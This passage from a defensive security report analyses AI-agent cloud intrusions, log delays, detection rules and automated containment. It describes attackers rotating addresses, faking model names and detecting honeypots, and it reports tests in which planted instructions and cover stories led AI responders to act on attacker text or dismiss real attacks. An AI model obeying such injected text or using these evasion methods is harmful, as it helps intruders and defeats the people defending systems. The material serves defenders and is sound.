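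Agents often gave false names too. Thirteen of the 15 models in the main experiment falsely claimed at some point to be a retired version of Claude, so a model's name in a log is poor evidence of which model ran an attack. The researchers therefore ignored any name on a list of common false ones and took the first plausible name that remained. If there was none, they compared the attacker's writing style with samples from known models. This identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on two of the decoys.

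When the researchers ordered six models to give a false name, they obeyed in 92% of runs. Writing style alone was still enough to identify the right model 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the order. An attacker can hide a model's name more easily than its writing style, although passing the text through a second model might hide the style too.

All the attackers in these experiments were AI agents, so the accuracy figures measure how well the method tells one model from another, not how often it would mistake a person for an agent. One decoy does offer a clue for telling agents from people. It displayed several keys and recorded the form in which attackers submitted them. Some agent software hides part of a key before the model sees it, and the model then tries to log in with the shortened version. A person copying the key from a screen is unlikely to make that mistake.

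Attackers can learn to recognise every kind of decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Defenders sometimes give the decoy away themselves, as in 20 runs of Pasquini and colleagues' own experiment, where the agent looked up the server's network name and found the word "trap" in it.

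### If the Langflow server was a decoy

Sysdig has never confirmed that the Langflow server was a honeypot, so what follows depends on an inference from Clark's wording and from the server staying vulnerable after the first report. Clark also writes that the credentials file the agent saved on the server was "logged as a captured artifact" by the system. A company protecting a customer's server might keep such a file, but it would have little reason to plant text there for an attacker to read. However, Clark calls the server a compromised Langflow instance throughout and never uses the word honeypot.

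If the server was a decoy, only attackers had a reason to send code to it. Sysdig could then attribute all of that code to them without having to separate out customers' work, which makes the record of the agent's commands more reliable. But Sysdig would also have decided what the agent found there, so the record is less reliable as evidence of the agent's choices. An agent that goes for a file store with a default password may behave differently on a server without one. This doesn't affect the evidence from the login repair, which the agent carried out against the separate database server that Clark describes as a real company's.

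Clark says the attacker used the first machine in the attack on the second. If the first machine was Sysdig's decoy, then the decoy's outbound connections carried an attack that destroyed someone else's production data. Sysdig hasn't said what limits it placed on those connections, and the first machine may not have been a decoy.

Anyone who sets up a decoy has to prevent this. It is safest to block all outbound connections and give the attacker fake services to attack inside the decoy's network. A complete block may make an attacker suspicious, but JadePuffer would have revealed a lot anyway. Its scheduled beacon ignored the replies it received, so a block might have gone unnoticed. When its download failed in the second intrusion, the agent carried on and wrote seven versions of its escape script. An owner who wants the attacker's files can route downloads through a separate machine that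 keeps a copy without delivering a working program.

The owner should test the block on outbound traffic from inside the decoy, since a setting may not do what its name suggests. Ghifiardi found that Docker's network settings didn't reliably stop outbound traffic from a monitoring program in the lab. On Google's cloud, the program could still look up public domain names, and stopping this required a firewall rule on the host.

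## Monitoring fast movement between servers and cloud accounts

A runtime sensor or a decoy may reveal an intruder on one server, but the data the intruder wants is often on another. Defenders have to combine several logs to follow the intruder between systems, and some of those logs arrive minutes late. Two intrusions that Sysdig recorded in May 2026 show how much an AI agent can do during that delay.

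### How attackers move and which logs record it

An attacker can connect from the compromised server to other machines on the network. An attacker with stolen credentials may no longer need that server, because a cloud key works from any computer that can reach the cloud provider. An SSH key, which allows remote login to a Linux server, works the same way. An attacker can also go through systems that manage many machines at once, such as Kubernetes or the cloud account itself, where a single request can start a container or return the passwords for a dozen services.

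| Movement | Log that records it | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from one machine to another | Network flow log | The account used, the content, and traffic that stays inside one machine |
| Request to a cloud account | Cloud audit log (CloudTrail on Amazon's cloud, AWS) | Reads of individual files, unless the owner switches them on |
| SSH login | Login log on the receiving server | Most of what the user does afterwards |
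| Database login | The database's own log | Often everything, since many databases don't record logins or queries by default |
| Request to Kubernetes | Kubernetes audit log | Commands sent directly to Docker |

AWS keeps 90 days of CloudTrail history without any setup, but only for requests that create, change or delete something. An attacker who reads a stored password changes nothing, so the owner has to set up a fuller record, called a trail, to see that the password was read.

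### The intrusion of May 10, 2026

The agent entered through the marimo flaw CVE-2026-39987, which attackers had exploited soon after its disclosure. It found two cloud credentials on the server and used them to fetch an SSH key from AWS Secrets Manager. It used the key to log in to a bastion, a server that administrators pass through to reach an internal network, and from there it copied data from a PostgreSQL database. The times below come from *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026).

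| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | Where it could have left a record |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to marimo's terminal and ran a command one second later | Runtime sensor, web request log |
| 18:24:14 | Began searching settings files and running programs for credentials | Runtime sensor |
| 19:26:31 | Asked AWS which account the first stolen key belonged to | CloudTrail |
| 19:26:52 | Made the first request for the SSH key | CloudTrail |
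| 19:30:30 | Logged in to the bastion | Bastion's login log |
| 19:31:40 | Searched the bastion for passwords, including a file with the database login | Runtime sensor |
| 19:31:53 | Asked the database for its list of tables | PostgreSQL's log, if configured |
| 19:32:23 | Requested six tables in the last of eight SSH sessions | PostgreSQL's log, if configured |

The eight SSH sessions took 113 seconds. Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but these times add up to 68 minutes 39 seconds. He also mentions a four-minute gap between the search for credentials and the first AWS request. That gap was 62 minutes, and four minutes better fits the time between the request for the SSH key and its first use. The attack started fast, paused for about an hour for unknown reasons, and then took 5 minutes 52 seconds to go from the first AWS request to the last database command.

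Clark says the agent copied the full contents of the database, but the commands he prints cover only six tables. He also argues that the agent guessed the table names, since nothing on the bastion identified the application. That is less certain than he suggests, because the agent tried to list the tables eight seconds before it requested the first one. However, the listing command as printed has a quoting mistake that would make it fail, so the agent may have guessed after all. The pace is better evidence of an agent. The last five commands Clark prints came 8 to 22 seconds apart, much like JadePuffer's login repair, and each used information from an earlier command.

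### Why the alerts should follow the credential

The agent sent its AWS requests through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs on Cloudflare's network and can send their requests from many different IP addresses. In one 22-second burst, AWS received 12 requests for the SSH key from 11 addresses.

An alert for more than five requests in a minute would have caught this burst if it counted requests by access key, but not if it counted them by address. The burst was 12 requests from 11 addresses, and an attacker with enough addresses could send a thousand requests without exceeding the limit at any of them. Lowering the limit to one request per address would flag many ordinary programs. Every request to AWS also carries the identity of the access key that signed it, which the attacker couldn't change without stealing another key. The attacker had two credentials, but even if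 the agent divided the requests between them, at least six would have used the same one. Counting requests for each secret would also work, since Clark describes the requests as redundant.

Ready-made rules don't always catch this pattern. Elastic's *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* groups requests by access key in half-hour windows, but by default it fires only if the key appears from at least two network companies and two cities and uses more than one AWS service. If all of the agent's requests came from Cloudflare, the rule would have missed them unless the key's owner was also using it from another network in the same half hour. The owner can relax these conditions, but that would produce more alerts. A contributor to Elastic's rules, imays11 (2026), in *[Rule Tuning] AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses*, wrote that the rule was still producing about 2,000 alerts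 a day after several rounds of adjustment, and narrowed it further.

Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* (2024) groups requests by user but triggers only when a user requests 20 different secrets, so 12 requests for one secret would not set it off. Fortinet's *PH RULE AWS Access Secret in Secrets Manager* raises an incident after a single read. It would have caught the agent, but it would also flag every application fetching its own password as normal.

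A rule's description can also differ from what the rule does. Elastic's *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key Correlated with Elevated Detection Alerts* (2026) is meant to raise the priority of a key that has set off two different alerts. According to its description, it groups alerts by access key, but the published query groups them by source address. An attacker who changes address with almost every request could set off both alerts without triggering this rule. Owners should read the query or test the rule by using a harmless key from two addresses.

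A sensible rule here would flag a key that is used from a new network and then used to list or read secrets. Elastic's *AWS Rare Source AS Organization Activity* makes a similar comparison, but it needs at least 100 earlier events from the identity's usual cloud network, so it doesn't work for keys that an application seldom uses. For those keys, the owner has to list the allowed networks.

### How late the logs arrive

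AWS says in *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* that CloudTrail delivers records about five minutes after a request on average, but it doesn't guarantee this. The best independent measurement is in *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (2023) by Cox, who works for Tracebit, a company that sells cloud decoys. In a week of records from Tracebit's own accounts, the average delay was about two and a half minutes. Ninety-nine percent of records arrived within slightly more than five minutes and fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten, but the slowest took over 16 hours.

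The delay also depends on how busy the account is in the region (the group of data centres) that handles the request. Cox thinks CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer when the first record arrives, then delivers all the records it has collected when the timer ends. In a busy region, a request usually arrives while the timer is already running, but in a quiet one it starts the timer and waits the full five minutes. A company that keeps a few important secrets in a region it rarely uses will therefore learn of a theft later. Cox wonders whether sending a harmless request every 30 seconds would shorten the wait. If his explanation is right, this should cut the average wait roughly in half, but he did not test it.

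Flow logs are slower. By default, AWS combines up to ten minutes of traffic into one record, or up to one minute on its newer Nitro servers, according to its *Flow log records*. It then takes about five minutes to deliver the record to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, or about ten to S3, its file storage.

The table applies these delays to the events of May 10. The CloudTrail rows start from the first request for the SSH key at 19:26:52, and the flow-log rows start from the first bastion login at 19:30:30.

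| Alert based on | Delay | Time of alert | Compared with the last database command |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail at Cox's average | 2 min 30 s | 19:29:22 | 3 min 1 s before |
| CloudTrail at five minutes | 5 min | 19:31:52 | 31 s before |
| CloudTrail at five minutes, with a rule that runs every 5 minutes | Up to 10 min | By 19:36:52 | Up to 4 min 29 s after |
| CloudTrail at five minutes, with a rule that runs every 15 minutes | Up to 20 min | By 19:46:52 | Up to 14 min 29 s after |
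| Flow log from a Nitro server, sent to CloudWatch | Up to about 6 min | By 19:36:30 | Up to 4 min 7 s after |
| Flow log with default settings, sent to S3 | Up to about 20 min | By 19:50:30 | Up to 18 min 7 s after |

Even with Cox's average delay, the alert comes only 68 seconds before the first bastion login. With a five-minute delay, the agent has been on the bastion for 82 seconds when the alert comes. The rule's schedule can add more delay than CloudTrail does, and is easier to change. Elastic's rule for multiple addresses runs every 15 minutes, while its *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP* rule runs every five.

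AWS also offers EventBridge, a service that passes events to other programs as they come in. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge EventBus announces support for read-only API events from CloudTrail* (2023) presents it as a way to detect threats in real time without repeatedly checking log files. But a normal EventBridge rule ignores read-only requests, which include most requests whose names begin with Get, List or Describe. To include them, the owner must set the rule's state to `ENABLED_WITH_ALL_CLOUDTRAIL_MANAGEMENT_EVENTS`, which can't be done in the web console. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's question forum, a user's rule for detecting reads of secrets didn't respond, and the suggested fix was this setting. A company that relies on EventBridge should read a test secret and time the alert.

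These figures are for AWS, and a company that uses another provider has to look up or measure that provider's delays.

### From a container to the cluster's secrets

On May 29 another agent broke in through the same marimo flaw. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent used a Docker socket to escape from the container and read an SSH key and the password file on the host. Container escape alerts could have caught those steps. The agent then turned to Kubernetes.

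Kubernetes runs applications in pods, which hold one or more containers. Every pod has a service account, an identity its programs can use to send requests to Kubernetes. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that Kubernetes by default puts a token for this account in a file inside the pod, where an attacker who takes over the application can read it.

The agent read the token and sent it to the API server, which receives all requests to the cluster. It got back database passwords, AWS keys, an OpenAI key, SSH keys and a private address for posting to Slack. Clark writes that it took the cluster's entire store of secrets, but the script he prints requests only those in the `default` namespace, one named section of the cluster. He also mentions text that someone had planted for the agent to find, so the server may have been a decoy and the secrets bait.

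The service account could read the secrets because somebody had given it permission. Three Kubernetes permissions matter most here: `get` reads one secret, `list` returns all of them, and `watch` reports them as they change. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that `list` and `watch` also reveal what the secrets contain, so removing only `get` does little to protect them. A US defence security guide, reproduced as STIG Viewer's *V-274884* (2026), tells auditors to report any account that has one of the three permissions without a documented need. Most applications need none of these permissions, since Kubernetes can give a pod its own secrets when the pod starts. Permission to create pods is nearly as dangerous, because an attacker can create a pod that receives any secret in the same namespace.

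Clark also recommends keeping tokens out of pods that don't use them, and both he and Unit 42 recommend short-lived tokens. Removing the token would have stopped this step, but a short lifetime would have done much less because the agent used the token from inside the pod, where Kubernetes keeps supplying a fresh one.

According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, Kubernetes records no requests until the owner supplies a policy that says what to log. For secrets, the Metadata level is enough because it records who made the request, when, and what they asked for. The most detailed level also stores the reply, which would copy the passwords into the log. Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes doesn't export these logs by default. Once the owner switches them on, AWS delivers them "within a few minutes" but doesn't guarantee that time. A company that runs its own cluster can get them sooner, since Kubernetes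 writes them straight to a file or sends them to another service in batches that wait at most 30 seconds by default.

The alert should fire when an application's service account lists secrets, even once. The agent's script, as printed, could have taken every secret from the reply to a single `list` request, so a rule that counts `get` requests might not have fired. Unit 42 suggests looking for tokens used from unusual addresses. This would help if an attacker took the token elsewhere, but it would probably have missed this agent, because the script contacted the API server by a name that works only inside the cluster.

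Attackers were using service accounts this way before AI agents did. In mid-2025, Unit 42 investigated a theft of millions in cryptocurrency. North Korean attackers had taken a powerful service account's token and used it to reach an exchange's financial systems. Unit 42 also reports that Kubernetes-related attack activity rose by 282% in a year. That number depends heavily on December 2025, when attackers were exploiting a flaw called React2Shell. For January to November alone, Unit 42's alert counts rose by 70%, from 113,176 to 192,448.

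### What JadePuffer's movements would have looked like

In the first JadePuffer intrusion, the agent scanned the internal network from the Langflow server and tried default passwords on the services it found. In a flow log, such a scan appears as one internal address contacting many others within a short time, on ports such as 3306 for MySQL, 5432 for PostgreSQL and 9000 for MinIO. Most connections carry little data, and the firewall refuses some. The agent also tried services by name, such as `minio.internal`, so a log of name lookups might have shown requests for machines that didn't exist.

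The individual services would have logged the password attempts if their owner had turned logging on. An alert that triggers only after ten failed logins on one service would miss an attacker who tries one or two default passwords on each. The defender has to group the failed logins by source address here, because JadePuffer's agent tried many accounts from one machine. On May 10, grouping by key worked because the marimo attacker used one or two keys from many addresses.

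MinIO would have recorded the access as successful, because the default password worked. The warning signs were the account name, `minioadmin`, and the move from listing buckets to fetching credential files. The flow log might not have contained any of this, because the scripts Clark prints connected to MinIO at `127.0.0.1`, the address a machine uses to reach itself, and flow logs don't cover traffic that never leaves the machine.

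The owner of the MySQL database would have seen much less. If a different company owned the Langflow server, or if it was Sysdig's decoy, the scan happened on someone else's network. The victim's network monitoring might have shown only an outside address that connected to the MySQL port and stayed connected, plus some requests to Nacos. The attacker had the correct root password, so there was no series of failed logins. The connection would have come from the Langflow server's address, so blocking the attacker's published address would not have stopped it.

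The amount of traffic would not have looked alarming either, because MySQL encrypted the Nacos settings itself after receiving a few lines of instructions, and deleting a database takes even fewer. An alert for any root login from an outside address, based on MySQL's login records, would have been enough to detect the attack. On most production servers, that alert should almost never fire.

### Which events to join, and for how long

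None of these logs shows a whole attack, so the defender has to link events that involve the same key, account or machine. The table gives a starting design. Its time windows are suggestions based on the cases above, and a company should adjust them after seeing how many false alarms they produce.

| Events to join | What links them | Window | Delay to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime alert on a server, then use of any credential it holds from another address | A list of the credentials on each server | Until the owner has replaced the credentials | About 5 minutes for cloud keys |
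| Access key appears on a new network, then lists or reads secrets | Access key | 30 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Someone reads an SSH key from the secrets manager, then logs in with it from a new address | The key's fingerprint, a short code that SSH logs record | 24 hours | Seconds for the login, about 5 minutes for the read |
| One machine contacts many internal services, then logs in to one | Source address | 30 minutes | 6 to 20 minutes for the flow log |
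| Runtime alert in a pod, then a request for secrets | Service account | 24 hours; a `list` request should raise an alert by itself | Seconds to a few minutes |

A 30-minute window works for detecting a burst of requests but is too short to connect a break-in with later use of stolen credentials. In the May Langflow case, the attacker first used the AWS key nine minutes after reading it, but on May 10 the gap was 62 minutes. JadePuffer returned to the same server within weeks, so defenders should monitor any credential that was on a compromised server until its owner has replaced it.

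The first join in the table is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on fast cloud logs. On May 10, a runtime alert on the agent's first command could have fired at 18:23:45, almost 63 minutes before the first AWS request. Cancelling the server's AWS keys within the hour would have prevented everything that followed. Another attacker might not pause, but an alert from the first server would still come before any record of the stolen keys being used.

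A rule can also miss late records entirely. If it runs every five minutes and searches for events from the previous six, it will never find a CloudTrail record that arrives seven minutes after its event. The rule should search by the time the record arrived, as Elastic's rule for rapid secret retrieval does, or look back further than the longest delay the company wants to cover.

AWS's threat detection service, GuardDuty, does some of this joining itself by connecting suspicious events over a rolling 24 hours. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection* says this is on by default, at no extra cost, for companies that use GuardDuty. AWS's *GuardDuty attack sequence finding types* lists an alert for several suspicious actions by the same credentials. For Kubernetes, the owner also has to turn on EKS Protection or Runtime Monitoring. The method is proprietary, so an outsider can't tell whether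 it would have caught the May 10 requests, or how soon. GuardDuty is a useful addition for a small team, but the owner should still write separate alerts for the most important secrets.

### What network segmentation blocks

Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only the connections that the applications need. For example, a Langflow server might be allowed to reach only two internal services, its own database and one file store. An agent scanning from that server would then find two services instead of, say, forty. The flow log would record the other 38 attempts as refused connections, which makes the scan easier to spot because a correctly configured application rarely tries to reach machines it doesn't need.

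Clark advises accepting management connections only from known addresses, which is a simple form of segmentation. His outbound traffic rules limit the same connections at their source.

Segmentation does little once the attacker has a valid credential for a route that the rules allow. Administrators were supposed to reach the internal database through the bastion. On May 10, the agent had the bastion's SSH key and found the database password there, so the network allowed each connection. Limiting which outside addresses could log in to the bastion would have helped more than another internal barrier, since the agent's sessions came from six Cloudflare addresses. Keeping the database password off the bastion would have stopped the agent from logging in to the database.

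Internal network rules had no effect on the AWS requests either, because those went from Cloudflare to Amazon without passing through the victim's network. The equivalent control is a condition in the key's permissions that makes AWS refuse requests from any address outside the company's own. Elastic recommends such limits after a key has been misused, but they are more useful beforehand. With the condition already in place, the agent's requests for the SSH key would have failed immediately, however late CloudTrail delivered the record. An attacker could get around the condition by sending the requests through the compromised marimo server, but would have to stay on that server, where a runtime sensor could detect the attacker.

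## Containing an attack within minutes

An alert limits the damage only if someone acts on it in time. Containment means stopping an attacker from doing more harm before anyone knows exactly what happened, for example by freezing a container or disabling a stolen key. A company may have only minutes to contain an AI agent, so it has to decide in advance which actions its software may take alone and which need a person's approval.

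### The 555 Benchmark

In October 2023, Sysdig (2023) proposed a target for cloud security teams called the 555 Benchmark. It allows five seconds to detect a threat, five minutes for triage (gathering the related signals and working out what they mean) and five minutes to start responding. Sysdig chose these limits because its researchers had found that attackers needed less than ten minutes to carry out an attack after finding an exploitable target. A team that used the full 10 minutes 5 seconds would therefore start to respond just after the average attack was over.

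The team has less time in total when the first alert is reliable. Sysdig's *The 555 Benchmark for Cloud Detection and Response* counts the last five minutes from "a high-fidelity detection", an alert very unlikely to be false. An alert on Langflow using the Docker socket needs almost no triage, so the team would have 5 minutes 5 seconds in all.

The 2023 announcement also says that attacks on systems companies run on their own premises take 16 days on average. Sysdig's *555 benchmark*, a later web page, describes the 16 days as a median dwell time, which is how long intruders go unnoticed. An intruder can do all the damage on the first day, so the figure doesn't show that cloud attacks are thousands of times faster.

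Attacks that take minutes also predate AI agents. According to SANS's *SOAR Into 2024*, the programme of a security event, an earlier cloud operation called SCARLETEEL could do damage in as little as 3 minutes 42 seconds. Morin wrote in July 2026 that the ten-minute figure still held now that attackers use AI.

Five-second detection depends on how quickly logs reach the detection software. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection methods on a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. With one of the better methods, the median detection time was 3 seconds when the software processed events as they arrived, 260 seconds when it processed them in five-minute batches, and 2,330 seconds (almost 39 minutes) in hourly batches. A runtime sensor can meet the five-second limit, but CloudTrail can't because its log files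 take minutes to arrive.

Most companies are much slower. CrowdStrike, which sells detection software, reported in *94% of Organizations Report Cloud Breaches* that 68% of surveyed organisations took at least 15 minutes to detect a cloud intrusion, and 51% took at least an hour.

### Administrator rights in eight minutes

On November 28, 2025, an attacker became an administrator of a company's AWS account in less time than the benchmark allows for a response. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the attack from CloudTrail logs. The attacker found a working access key in storage that the owner had left public. The key belonged to a user who could read most of the account and change the code of its Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on request.

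| Minutes since the theft | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copied the key from public storage |
| 6 | Tried to take on several roles; those named `admin` and `Administrator` failed, but three others worked |
| 8 | Replaced the code of a function that ran with administrator rights |
| 11 | Created a new user, `backdoor-admin`, with full administrator rights |
| 58–111 | Ran AI models at the owner's expense |
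| 65–95 | Searched the account's secrets, storage and databases |
| 102 | Rented a server for training AI models, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes |
| 111 | Lost access |

The new code created an access key for an existing administrator and returned it in the function's output. The attacker needed three versions because the first targeted a user called `adminGH`, who was not an administrator. A related script referred to a GitHub project that doesn't exist, which is one reason Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote much of the code. They call the attack AI-assisted, so a person may have directed it throughout.

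The attacker kept the administrator rights for another 103 minutes. Somebody then cut off the access, but Brucato and Clark don't say who or how. If an alert had fired at the start, a response at 10 minutes 5 seconds would have been too late to stop the attacker from becoming an administrator, but it would still have come almost 55 minutes before the main search of the owner's data.

### How the first alert decides the outcome

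The table applies both versions of the benchmark to this attack and three others. It assumes every alert fires within five seconds, which is optimistic for the November case because CloudTrail delivers its records late.

| First alert | Next serious step | Time between them | Response after 10 min 5 s | Response after 5 min 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 10: first command on the marimo server | First use of a stolen AWS key | 62 min 46 s | 52 min 41 s before | 57 min 41 s before |
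| May 10: login to the bastion | Last database command | 1 min 53 s | 8 min 12 s after | 3 min 12 s after |
| November 2025: new function code | New administrator account | About 3 min | About 7 min after | About 2 min after |
| First JadePuffer intrusion: MySQL reads system files | Encryption of the Nacos settings | At least about 8 min | Up to about 2 min after | At least about 3 min before |
| Second JadePuffer intrusion: use of the Docker socket | Script for live encryption | At least 5 min 27 s | Up to 4 min 38 s after | At least 22 s before |

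The first two rows describe the same attack. A team that met the benchmark could have prevented the database theft with most of an hour to spare or failed to stop it, depending on which server triggered the alarm. An extra sensor on an exposed server may therefore help more than a faster response team.

Most of the intervals in the table are best measured in minutes. Roey Eliyahu, Salt Security's chief executive, told ITPro that the time between the first signal and serious damage "is now measured in seconds, not hours", but none of these cases supports "seconds". The shortest interval is almost two minutes, and it starts from an alert late in the attack. Eliyahu bases his argument on how quickly the agent retried a failed step, but the 31-second login repair shows only how long the agent took to correct one mistake. He is right that a team that needs hours would have been too late in every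 case here. A company whose first alert is for the deletion of a database may receive it too late to prevent the damage.

### What software can do without asking

An action is suitable for automation if taking it because of a false alarm does little harm and someone can reverse the action quickly. The table covers five common actions.

| Action | Who decides | Trigger | Harm of a false alarm | How to undo it | Evidence to save first |
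|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a container | Software | Langflow uses the Docker socket | One application stops | Unfreeze it, or start a clean copy | Memory and files |
| Block a server's outbound traffic | Software | A runtime alert on that server | Calls to AI providers and other services fail | Remove the firewall rule | Open connections and recent name lookups |
| Suspend a cloud key | Software, except for keys that critical services use | The key appears on a new network and reads secrets | Every program that uses the key fails | Reactivate the key | Its recent requests, and any users or keys it created |
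| Freeze a database account | Software for root; a person for an application's account | Login from an address that isn't on the approved list | Administrators or customers lose access | Unlock it from a second administrator account | Running queries and open connections |
| Shut down a production service | A person | Encryption or deletion is under way and narrower actions have failed | Customers lose the service, and unfinished work may be lost | Restart it and check the data | Memory and query logs, which may contain an encryption key |

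Disconnecting a container from the network would stop an attacker from sending new commands, but JadePuffer's last script needed none, and the Docker socket it used doesn't depend on the network. Freezing the container's processes would have stopped the script and kept its memory for investigators. It would not have stopped any program the script had already started on the host, so an alert on a privileged container should lead to action on the host as well.

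Locking a MySQL account similarly prevents new logins but leaves existing connections open, so responders also have to close those. The encryption script that Clark reproduces opened its own connection, so locking the account before then would have stopped it.

Sysdig's benchmark document suggests destroying compromised machines and replacing them with clean versions. This is quick in the cloud, but it destroys any evidence that hasn't been copied first. A new Langflow container built from the same old version would also still have the flaw that JadePuffer's operator used to get back in.

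### How well automated response has worked in tests

In Canale's simulation, software that acted on a language model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, at a median of 8.9 minutes and with 6 reviews a day. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks, but the median was 28.7 minutes and the work took 76 reviews a day.

In the simulated company, which had 200 staff and dozens of attacks a day, two of the 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless activity. Ordinary activity causes these false alarms, so a real company of that size with one attack a month might still see about two mistaken actions a day, or 60 for every real attack. Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and the possible harm is small.

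An earlier test, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), gave four AI models the power to isolate machines, block internet domains and reset user accounts while a simulated attack unfolded over 15 steps. GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 of its trials, on average at about the fourth step, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually waited until about the eleventh step and did so in 45%. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. The scoring didn't penalize letting the attack continue, so the test doesn't show whether waiting longer, as Sonnet did, would have been better for the victim. These four models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

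AWS staff have published better figures for their own agent, though it only judged alerts and didn't act on them. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 794 cases. It recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although their figures for the separate types of alert imply a rejection rate closer to 69%. It rejected only 47.8% of the false alarms about malicious files, the type of alert most like JadePuffer's activity on the Langflow server. They say human analysts typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those numbers come from operational records, not the same test.

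### An illustrative example of the costs

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the AI agent's error rates. A company gets 20 serious alerts a week, or 1,040 a year, and one of them is a real attack on a database worth $500,000. Having a person check an alert costs $50. Wrongly isolating a container costs $2,000, and wrongly shutting down the production service costs $40,000. Immediate action saves the database 90% of the time, compared with 40% if the company waits for a person to check.

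The "strong" alerts in the table are those about the Docker socket or a privileged container. There is about one a week, and the real attack triggers one. In the last row, an AI agent with the overall error rates from the AWS test decides which containers to isolate, and a person checks only the ones it chooses.

| Policy | Wrongful actions a year | Their cost | Checks | Expected loss from the attack | Total |
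|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks before any action | 0 | $0 | $52,000 | $300,000 | $352,000 |
| Isolate on every alert | 1,039 | $2,078,000 | $52,000 | $50,000 | $2,180,000 |
| Isolate on strong alerts only | 51 | $102,000 | $52,000 | $50,000 | $204,000 |
| Shut down production on strong alerts | 51 | $2,040,000 | $52,000 | $50,000 | $2,142,000 |
| AI agent decides | 277 | $554,000 | $14,000 | $63,000 | $631,000 |

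Isolating on strong alerts is the cheapest policy, even though 51 of those 52 alerts are false. Acting immediately instead of waiting for a person saves an average of $250,000 per real attack, enough to cover the cost of 125 wrongful isolations but only six wrongful shutdowns.

The agent does badly here because 99.9% of the cases in this example are false alarms, compared with 40% in the AWS test. An agent that mistakes about a quarter of false alarms for attacks will isolate something harmless most working days. A company can find its own break-even point by counting a month's alerts and estimating what an hour without each application would cost. Making isolation easier to undo can lower that cost.

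### When the agent tries another route

JadePuffer's agent changed its approach when its download failed and when Nacos rejected its forged token. If a defender blocks one connection and then waits, the agent may simply try another method. When a server already has a runtime alert, defenders should treat a refused connection as a reason to freeze the container.

The automatic response should also suspend the credentials the server holds. In the May 10 attack, Clark writes, the agent's session on the marimo server ended 48 minutes before the agent used the first stolen AWS key. Isolating the server by then would not have stopped the agent from using the key.

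### When one credential stays valid

In the November attack, suspending the stolen key in the twelfth minute would have done little good. The attacker already had a key for an existing administrator and a new administrator account. The attacker had also taken on several roles, and AWS lets such a temporary session continue until it expires, even after the owner disables the key that started it, unless the owner revokes the session separately. Brucato and Clark count 19 compromised identities in total, which are five users and 14 role sessions. (The sessions used only six different roles, so there were 11 distinct users and roles.)

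The attacker was also preparing ways to return. One was a function with a public web address that would have given new credentials to anyone who visited it, but the attacker lost access before setting it up. Another was a script for the rented server that would have opened a programming tool to the internet. That access would have worked even after the owner revoked every AWS key.

A responder therefore has to search the logs for everything the stolen key created, then for everything those new identities created, and continue until nothing new turns up. The company may not have time for this. The compromised account belonged to a larger AWS organisation, whose administrators can set a policy that overrides the permissions of every user and role in the account. A policy denying everything would have stopped all 19 identities with a single change. It would also have stopped the company's own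 programs, so a person should decide whether to apply it.

AI agents aren't yet reliable at this sort of search. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on copies of ten compromised cloud servers, and no model found and fixed every problem on any server. The models usually found the problems that an alert pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that hadn't set off an alert.

### When the attacker controls the response

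An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic response can use that response to cause damage. If software locks an account after several failed logins, anyone who can reach the login page can lock out the account's owner. AI responders add another risk because they read text that the attacker may have written. Barnes planted instructions in emails and logs, and counted how often a model used a name or address from them in its own actions. Obvious commands worked in at most 7% of cases, but instructions that fitted the context worked in 15–25%.

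Attackers can also persuade an AI model to dismiss an attack. In Canale's tests, the attacker added cover stories to fields such as a program's command line, for example that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. After one attempt, a small Gemini model dismissed 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have reported, and within eight attempts it dismissed 56%. The larger Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

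Canale's best design uses fixed rules to limit what the model can decide. The highest-risk alerts go straight to a person, and the model can dismiss others only when its confidence is very high. In the first three simulations, Gemini 4 made the final decision on 25 detected attacks and missed none of them, but it missed four of 23 in three new simulations. Fixed rules can limit containment in the same way. A model may summarise the evidence and suggest an action, but the list of machines that software can isolate shouldn't depend on text an attacker could have written.

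The safest triggers are actions an outsider can perform only after breaking in, such as making Langflow connect to the Docker socket. The company can also exclude its login system, backups and main databases from automatic shutdown, and limit how many machines the software may isolate in an hour. An attacker could use up that limit before starting the real attack, so the software should alert the person on call as soon as it reaches the limit.

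## Preventing data theft and checking whether it happened

Containment can stop an attack, but the owner still has to find out whether the attacker had already copied any data to their own systems, which is called exfiltration. A backup can't undo exfiltration, and the owner may have to report it to customers and regulators.

### The evidence from the two intrusions

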